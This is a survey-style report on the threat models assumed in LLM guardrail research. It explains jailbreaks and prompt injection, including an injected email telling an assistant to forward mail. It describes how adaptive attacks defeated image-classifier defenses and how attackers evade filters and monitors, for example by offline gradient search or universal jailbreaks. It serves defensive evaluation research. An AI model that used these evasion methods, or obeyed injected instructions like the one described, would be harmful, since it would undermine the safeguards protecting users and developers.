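# What attackers LLM guardrail papers assume: knowledge, access and query budgets

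## What a guardrail is and what a threat model states

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it. Companies offer LLMs as chatbots, coding tools and agents that read mail or browse the web. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an LLM from giving harmful output or obeying a hostile instruction. It can be instructions placed before the user's message, an extra round of training, or a separate program that reads messages to or from the model and blocks some of them. A paper that proposes a guardrail usually reports that most attacks that worked on the unprotected model now fail. Whether they would also fail in real use depends on what the attacker knows, which parts of the input they control and how often they can try. A threat model states what is assumed about each of these.

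### Users who attack and third parties who attack

A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in computer security), describe it as a transformation. The attacker takes a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would refuse, rewrites it as $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$ and sends $P_j$. A judge, often another model, then compares the response with the original request and returns "true" if the response fulfills it. The judge does not see $P_j$, because the rewriting may hide the harmful intent from the judge too. Many jailbreaks that work for one question fail for others. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain, so the attacker does not have to find a new jailbreak for each question.

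A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in data the model reads, to make the model act against its user's interests. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize the day's mail, and one message might tell the assistant to forward the others to a stranger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to the fact that LLMs receive data and instructions through the same channel. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a form field.

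Usage of "prompt injection" varies. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, also count "direct" injection, where the user types text that overrides the application's own instructions. They define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, so an attack can be both, but talking a support bot into recommending a competitor is only an injection. The narrower sense, which requires a third party, is more useful for threat models because it separates that third party from the user, whose position is very different.

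A jailbreaker writes the whole user message, sees the answer and can reword the message and try again. *LocalAlign* (2026) describes the usual assumption about an injector, who can change only the untrusted data, while the system's and the user's commands stay fixed and benign. The injector often never sees the model's answer, and learns that the attack worked only from its effects, such as the arrival of a forwarded email. But the injector needs no account with the service, and the user is often the victim. A guardrail that stops one of these attackers may be ineffective against the other.

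### Four families of guardrail

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort 12 published defenses into four families:

- Prompting defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting, for instance, marks the untrusted data so that the model can recognize it and not follow instructions inside it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data so that the model does not lose sight of it.
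- Training against attacks changes the model itself: developers generate attack prompts and fine-tune the model to resist them. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, StruQ and MetaSecAlign for prompt injections.
- Filtering adds a monitor, a component that reads inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) and flags or blocks them. Several published monitors are small language models that their makers fine-tuned on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks.
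- Hidden checks rely on a secret that the attacker presumably does not know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and flags the data as hostile if the key does not come back.

Damianakis and Psounis also list approaches outside this scheme, such as system designs that restrict what an agent may do with untrusted data, regardless of what the model outputs.

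### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

The standard account of threat models in machine learning predates LLM guardrails. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote it for people who defend classifiers, such as programs that label pictures, against inputs altered to cause a wrong label. They divide a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that defenders should state these assumptions because a claim of security must be falsifiable. Without stated limits, a defender can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, or an attacker can trivially refute the claim by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). An attacker who succeeds only by exceeding the limits has not broken the defense, but has learned something useful about it.

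The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Attackers facing a malware detector want a malicious program to pass as harmless, and may have no interest in getting a harmless program flagged as malicious. Guardrail papers vary more than one might expect in how they define success. The StruQ evaluation counts an attack as successful if the model prints a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, which is very different from getting an agent to delete a file.

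Capabilities are what the attacker can change, and by how much. Work on images bounds this by requiring the altered image $x'$ to stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, so that, for example, no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. A jailbreaker can send any text, so a guardrail paper has to specify other limits: which part of the input the attacker controls, whether they may spread an attack over several turns of a conversation, and the query budget, which is the number of inputs they may send before the evaluator records success or failure. Computing power is a poor choice of limit. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of it, arguing that a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours lacks the kind of hardness that protects a cipher.

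For knowledge, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture
- its weights
- the training algorithm
- the training data
- the randomness the defense uses when it runs (either the values drawn or only their distribution)
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may query the model
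- the type of output a query returns, e.g. a score for every label or only the top label

In their view, any compelling threat model lets the attacker know at least the architecture and training algorithm, and query the model. A threat model for an LLM guardrail also has to cover items that this list did not need, such as the wording of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the score at which a monitor blocks.

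Athalye and colleagues wrote a list because researchers were already using "white-box" and "black-box" for slightly different things. They still do. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, training data included, whereas Nasr and colleagues do not mention the training data. The latter distinguish three levels of access:

| Level | What the attacker gets | What that allows |
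|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights, internal states and gradients | Computing which change to the input moves the output most |
| Black-box with scores | Replies to any input, plus the model's probabilities or similar scores | Seeing whether a failed attempt came closer than the last one |
| Black-box, text only | Replies to any input and nothing else | Learning from refusals and answers alone |

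A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the input. An attacker with a lower level of access can sometimes get around that limit with a transfer attack, in which they prepare the attack on a model whose weights are public, then use it on the closed model. Access is also separate from knowledge of the defense, since someone with text-only access to a chatbot may well have read the paper that describes its filter.

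### Why the attacker should know the design

Security engineers base their assumptions about what an attacker knows on a rule from an article on military ciphers, *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883). The second of its six rules says that a system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The system here means the tables, code books and devices, but not the key, which the correspondents can change. Kerckhoffs argued that if too many people hold a secret system, any engagement in which one of them takes part can expose it, even if nobody is disloyal. An army with such a system can hardly let anyone below the commanders-in-chief use it.

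*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the principle, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system."

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in a 1975 paper, pages of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles*. They added that outsiders can review an open design without weakening it, that a skeptical user can check that it is good enough, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. In a footnote they record a dissenting view, common among people used to military security, that a design should not depend on secrecy but should stay secret anyway, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and detection more likely. This seems a fair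 argument for a company deciding how much to publish about its monitor, but a weak one for a research paper, which reveals the design by describing it. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluations to assume an attacker who knows the defense completely, apart from a small secret such as a key or fresh randomness.

### What a 1% success rate means

Guardrail papers mostly report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack targets, such as forbidden questions or planted instructions, on which the attacker succeeds within the attempts allowed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Neither means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. Even a 1% false positive rate can be a problem, because a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would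 block 10,000 of them.

Suppose a filter reads each prompt before a chatbot does. Its makers collect 1,000 published jailbreak prompts, each for a different forbidden question, and confirm that every one works on the unprotected chatbot. With the filter on, ten still get a forbidden answer, so the makers report an attack success rate of 1%. They used a static test set, which is a fixed list of known attacks that nobody changed in response to the defense, and they tried each prompt only once.

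For an attacker who does not know of the filter and copies a prompt from a similar collection, 1% is about right, though with ten successes in 1,000, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Published papers also measure this case. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defense that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes an attacker unaware of the defense, one who knows that some such defense is active, and one who knows the exact rule and can optimize against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they measure only the unaware attacker, and the paper disclaims robustness against the one who knows the rule. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the unaware attacker, and call success against one an "absolute bare-minimum".

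An attacker who knows the filter's design can build an adaptive attack, which is one designed after the defense is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. If the filter learned from public jailbreak collections, the attacker will write prompts that look nothing like them. For this attacker, the 1% is only a lower bound, since they could always reuse the old prompts. The true rate might be 2% or 100%, and we can't tell which from the makers' experiment.

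Even an attacker who knows nothing about the filter is much more likely to succeed with 1,000 attempts at a single question. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed with probability $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or about 99.996%. Real attempts are not independent, and a filter without randomness always returns the same verdict for the same prompt. But the attacker can vary the prompt, for example by putting their question into each of the makers' 1,000 published prompts and keeping whatever gets through. If one of those prompts also works for most other questions, it is a universal jailbreak, and the attacker will then usually need only one attempt per question.

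An attacker who holds the filter's weights can search offline. They run a private copy, follow its gradients toward wordings that it scores as harmless, and send the service only a prompt that has already passed. A limit on attempts at the service barely affects them, and the service has no failed attempts to detect. They still need a prompt that the chatbot will answer, which may take some queries or a transfer attack. If they also hold the chatbot's weights, they can run the chatbot without the filter, and the 1% doesn't apply to them.

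## How defenses for image classifiers were published and broken, 2017–2020

Researchers who defended image classifiers faced adaptive attackers several years before LLM guardrails became common. Their papers mostly assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the defense, but their experiments simulated a weaker one. When other researchers carried out the attacks that those assumptions permitted, most of the defenses failed.

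### The norm-bounded attacker

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model mislabels it. A classifier might label a picture "dog" even though a person still sees a cat.

Researchers define "slightly" with a distance limit, $\epsilon$, and call an attacker who must stay within it norm-bounded. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under $\ell_2$, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The usual bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

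Real attackers have no reason to respect such a bound, but it makes an attack's success easy to check. A picture of a cat should still show a cat after a change this small, so any other label is an error and nobody has to judge the output.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

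$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. The loss $L$ grows as the model gives the true label less probability. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss within distance $\epsilon$ of the image, and the defender looks for weights that make this loss small on average across images. If the worst-case loss for a given image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the model, no matter what the attacker knows.

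Attackers can't feasibly compute the inner maximum exactly for large networks, so they approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image and computes how the loss responds to each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit, and repeats.

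Any such attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The accuracy a paper reports under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, the share of images it would label correctly against the best possible attack. Reported accuracy can be high because the defense is good or because the attack is weak.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 it was standard practice to test defenses against iterative attacks like PGD. Athalye and colleagues noticed that many new defenses resisted these attacks only because they made the gradient useless. The adversarial examples were still there, but PGD could no longer find them. They called the effect obfuscated gradients, and described three kinds:

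- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defense rounds pixel values, and a rounded value doesn't respond to a tiny change.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the image or the network on every run, so that a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that put the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. Over so many steps, the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows until it is unusable.

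Thermometer encoding is a clear case of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, which fill up like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. A pixel can move from 0.61 to 0.69 without changing any bit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find an attack. The designers knew this and wrote their own attack, which searched over the bits. The network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack at $\epsilon = 0.031$.

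Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the network forward, but replaced it with a ramp when they computed the gradient backward. For the bit at position $k$ out of $l$, the ramp is

$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1)$$

The ramp has a slope, unlike the staircase, so the attacker learns which way to push each pixel. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Accuracy fell to 1% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and to 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$, no better than for an undefended network.

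The designers had also combined their encoding with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. This is probably because the network had trained against the weak bit-searching attack. The original paper's results already suggested that this attack was weak, since adversarial examples transferred from another model had lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it.

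The general technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It is especially simple against defenses that clean up an image before classifying it. Such a defense computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier. Since $g$ should return almost the same image, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

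With BPDA, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the original. This worked on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move a suspicious image back toward typical ones. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation, and claimed 46% accuracy under attack. BPDA avoids computing gradients through the generative model, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

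Against randomized defenses, the attacker averages. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ before classifying, the gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient, which a handful of samples can estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

This technique, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), requires the attacker to know only the distribution of the defense's random values, not which values it will draw. Stochastic Activation Pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested only against attacks that took a single gradient step. Averaging gradients over ten runs at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers tested an attack tuned to a small fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy,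 and called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Some defenses needed both ideas. One paper proposed a set of transformations, including a method that rebuilds the image from patches of clean images, and reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest. Its designers credited the attacker's ignorance of the random choices. BPDA combined with EOT left 0%. (In a footnote, Athalye and colleagues allow that the patch method may be stronger against someone who does not know exactly how it works.)

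"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined all nine defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, with a 45% success rate on handwritten digits. The claims of the other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

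All of these attacks stayed within the distance and access limits each paper specified, so they showed that the papers' claims were wrong. The threat models were fine, but the papers' own experiments did not test them.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a test is suffering from obfuscated gradients:

- single-step attacks beat iterative ones
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
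- attacks with no distance limit fall short of 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger $\epsilon$ does not raise the success rate

They warned that the list of five signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel et al., 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds learned amounts of noise inside the network, shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at $\epsilon = 4/255$, an adversarially trained network had 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and adding noise to its weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged over 25 noise samples, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

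### Thirteen defenses that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

The obvious remedy was for authors to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, as guidelines such as the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues asked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses with such a test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The upward trend seems clear, but the figures are rough because they rest on small collections of papers, starting with ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues' own notes also record no explicit adaptive analysis for three of the thirteen defenses they studied.

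Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially weakened all thirteen. They report results for every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop the ones that were hard to break. Twelve of the teams that built the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

Six of the defenses show the main problems. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, except for Ensemble Diversity, where $\epsilon = 0.01$.

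| Defense | Problem with the original test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Relied on gradients that the defense destroys, and on transfer attacks | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable gradients | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Too few attack steps | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Reused an older attack without averaging over randomness | 50% | 32% |
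| Mixup Inference | Averaged finished attacks, not gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | Attack pursued the wrong objective | 55% | 37% |

Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to make different predictions from one another. The original evaluation used many attacks, but most were close relatives of PGD and took only ten steps. Breaking the defense required no insight into how it worked. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points lowered it to 7%, and a different type of attack, also repeated a few times, reduced it to zero.

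ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The ME-Net paper tested this defense with BPDA, an attack technique that had broken similar defenses, and restarted the attack several times. But each step still followed a gradient from one random draw, and averaging over 40 draws per step was far more effective. The evaluation of Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images, had a similar flaw. The Mixup Inference paper ran several attacks, each weakened by the randomness, and averaged the resulting perturbations, which did not produce a strong attack. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the blending step itself, accuracy dropped almost to the underlying model's 42.5%.

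The error-correcting-codes paper presented its curve of accuracy against distance as evidence that the defense was genuine, but the curve showed that the attack was failing. The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$, a distance at which an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray. No classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The attack failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code ruined the gradient.

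Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to hold because they thought its creators had "done everything right". The defense trains one detector per class. In the version in the table, the detector with the highest score determines the label, and the system rejects the input if even that score is low. The defense's paper tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. This can fail even with unlimited changes to the image, because the correct class's score might rise just as much. A better attack chose one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above all the others. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found inconsistent objectives in several of the papers.

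The same problem affected tests of detectors. "The Odds are Odd" proposed a detector that flags images whose class scores shift unusually under random noise. Standard attacks produce images abnormally close to or far from the boundary between two classes, so the detector caught many of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their images.

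These attacks used only tools already in the literature and were simpler than those in the original papers. They worked because more effort went into finding out why an attack failed. Researchers who propose a defense have little incentive to do this, since they hope attacks on it will fail. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. So an attack that was adaptive against one defense is only a fixed test when someone reuses it on another.

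### What survived

Adversarial training held up best among the defenses without proofs. At each training step, the developers run PGD against the current network, then update the weights to make it label the attacked images correctly. This approximates the min-max problem above. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a white-box attacker at $\epsilon = 8/255$, and 64% against transfer attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% and could not push accuracy below the reported white-box figure.

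Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the inner attack, PGD, could be trusted. They started it from 100,000 random points for each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence is not a proof, and it applies to networks with usable gradients. Later researchers added adversarial training to defenses that disrupt the gradient, such as thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net, and the combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone.

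Certified defenses replace the attack with a proof. The best known is randomized smoothing. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label has probability at most $p_B$. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

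$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The intuition is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority can't turn into a minority.

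This guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It assumes nothing about what the attacker knows or how often they try, only a limit on how much they can change the image. But the radii are small. At radius 1, an attacker could change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% and 44% respectively. The defender also has to run the network many times per image to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

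A newer approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work. If the scores can change by at most $L$ times the $\ell_2$ distance between two inputs, and the top score leads the next by $m$, then no change to the input smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the label. Computing this bound takes one run of the network and no sampling. The main criticism has been poor performance on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to a billion parameters and reports "non-vanishing" performance on ImageNet. A certified label can still be wrong, and if the network is confidently wrong about an image, it will stay wrong throughout the certified radius.

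### Where image robustness stands

Progress since 2020 has been real but slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled results for 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024:

| Benchmark and $\ell_\infty$ bound | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best undefended model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
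| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so they are upper bounds too. None of the 186 models matches the best undefended model's accuracy on unaltered images, partly because some use older or smaller networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended models' accuracy on unaltered images is on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended networks of the same or similar design.

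More computing power probably won't close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted trends for how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model size and data, and predicted a plateau near 90%. From a small study, they estimated that human performance would plateau at about the same point, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. So even the assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter what an image shows is only approximately true.

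The problem has moved from laboratory classifiers to commercial chatbots that accept images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image models to alter pictures, then submitted them to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and other deployed systems without access to their weights. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify a person or accept explicit content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They describe robustness to altered images as "still largely unsolved" and stress that an attacker who tests several variants first would succeed more often.

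### What carries over to text

The lesson about evaluation also applies beyond images. A failed attack is evidence for a defense only to the extent that it was a serious attempt to break that particular defense. A guardrail paper that reuses published jailbreaks, or an attack tuned to a different filter, has the same weakness as the 2018 papers that took one gradient step. If a guardrail involves randomness, the test has to account for it by averaging gradients or, failing that, by repeating attempts.

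Consistent objectives matter at least as much for text. A jailbreaker has to get the prompt past the filter and still get a useful answer from the model behind it. An automated attack that pursues only one of these goals, or balances them badly, will fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail's strength. Some of the warning signs also apply to text. Evaluators should be suspicious if attackers with text-only access beat attackers who have the filter's weights, or if a much larger query budget barely raises the success rate.

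The technical methods carry over less well to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. Limiting how far an attacker could change an image made sense because the right answer depends on the input. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever prompt produced it, so researchers almost always let the jailbreaker send any text. Success is also harder to measure because it depends on a judge's verdict.

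Text is also discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel by 0.01 but cannot replace a word with one that is 1% different, so gradients are much less useful for finding changes that help. Rando and colleagues report that automated searches on text still did worse than human experts, whereas PGD reliably beat people on images.

Both kinds of defense that survived for image classifiers, adversarial training and certificates, are weaker for language models. Adversarial training worked because PGD came close to the worst case at every step. Developers who train a language model on a collection of known jailbreaks have no comparably strong attack to train against, and thermometer encoding showed that a model trained against a weak attack can still fall to a stronger one. Certificates need a set of permitted changes that is small enough to reason about, and Rando and colleagues see "little hope" for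 principled defenses without one. Negative results are also less informative for language models. When PGD fails against an image classifier with well-behaved gradients, that is decent evidence that few adversarial examples lie within $\epsilon$, but an automated search for jailbreaks can easily fail where a person would succeed in an afternoon.

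## The attackers that LLM defense papers describe

Most of the image-classifier papers described a strong attacker but tested against a weak one. Papers on LLM guardrails often do the same, and many also describe the attacker incompletely. For example, if a paper gives no query budget, readers can't tell whether an attack that needs 500 attempts refutes its claim.

### Early defenses and the suffix attack

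Several well-known guardrails from 2023 and 2024 were designed to counter one kind of attack, whose main example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when the attacker appends it to a forbidden request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defenses, describes the features of these suffixes that defenders came to rely on: they sit in one place, they read as gibberish, and small edits break them.

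Perplexity filtering targets the gibberish in GCG strings. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and the filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000.

SmoothLLM exploits the fragility. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If the changes break the attack in any one copy with probability $\alpha$, then with $N$ copies the defense succeeds with probability

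$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, $\alpha = 0.8$ gives 99.4%, but $\alpha = 0.1$ gives only 0.2%. Voting therefore helps only if edits usually break the attack.

Erase-and-Check assumes that the attacker adds tokens (words or parts of words) only at the end of a harmful request. It deletes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens, one of those versions is the original request. The defense therefore catches these prompts at least as often as the filter catches the original requests.

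The guarantees for SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check depend on the form of the attack, but a jailbreaker can write a fluent paragraph instead of adding a suffix. According to its own paper, the perplexity filter fails on prompts written by people.

Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model itself, was tested against an attacker with far more access. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers included an attack on the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Only someone who has the model's weights can alter these. The evaluation still didn't establish robustness, since Schwinn and Geisler later reached 100% success with three modifications to the same attack.

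### Eight threat models from 2026

Three recent papers propose new guardrails. *AlcaTRAz* inserts punctuation at set positions in every prompt to disrupt the wording of jailbreaks. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each prompt to a structured summary, rebuilds the prompt from the summary alone and checks whether anything important is missing. It also has a model judge whether the original prompt is harmful, and blocks the prompt if either check flags a problem. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a model grade each prompt from 0 to 100, and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the numbers rather than the number it writes.

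Five other papers evaluate existing defenses:

- Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, test 15 defenses, alone and in combination.
- Xu and colleagues test five defenses against 13 attacks.
- Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, test four simple ones, such as a keyword blacklist.
- Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, test Progent, which checks every action an agent wants to take against a list of permissions.
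- Pratap and colleagues test six defenses that act on the prompt.

In the table, "not stated" means that the paper's threat model is silent on the point.

| Paper | Access to the model | Knowledge of the defense | Query budget | Turns | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlcaTRAz* | Not stated | Three levels, from none to the exact rule | Not stated | Not stated | Static |
| Yin and colleagues, DoubtProbe | Text only | Cannot see its internals; design not stated | Not stated | One prompt | Static, plus three attacks that respond to feedback |
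| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, SelfGrader | Text only, or white-box | Not stated | At most $E$ rounds, no value given | One by default | Mostly static, plus several adaptive attacks |
| Luo and Han, 15 defenses | Text only | Not stated | 5 to 80, depending on the attack group | One | Existing attacks, repeated within the budget |
| Xu and colleagues, five defenses | Text only, or white-box | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Existing attacks, some over several turns |
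| Niloy and Rahaman, four defenses | Text only | Cannot see the system prompt | "Multiple queries" | Not stated | Static, one try per prompt |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Progent | Writes some of the data the agent reads | Knows the design | Not stated | Not stated | Static, plus one handwritten adaptive attack |
| Pratap and colleagues, six defenses | Text only | Does not know which defense is in place | Not stated | One or several | Static |

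The papers most often assume that the attacker has text-only access. Only Narisetty and colleagues assume, without qualification, that the attacker has full knowledge of the defense. *AlcaTRAz* describes such an attacker but explicitly does not claim robustness against them. Most of the other papers don't mention what the attacker knows about the defense.

The query budget is the least specified assumption. Only Luo and Han give numbers. As a baseline, they sent plain harmful requests without a jailbreak and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Averaged over six models, 22.7% of requests succeeded within five attempts and 36.8% within 80. For Vicuna, an older open model, the rate rose from 58% to 98%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a query budget, even when the attacker has no skill.

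The stability tests by Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used every attack to generate ten prompts for each of twelve questions. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate across their ten models, at 66.6%, but gave mixed results on all twelve questions. For an attack like this, the number of tries an evaluator allows heavily affects whether they record a success on a given question.

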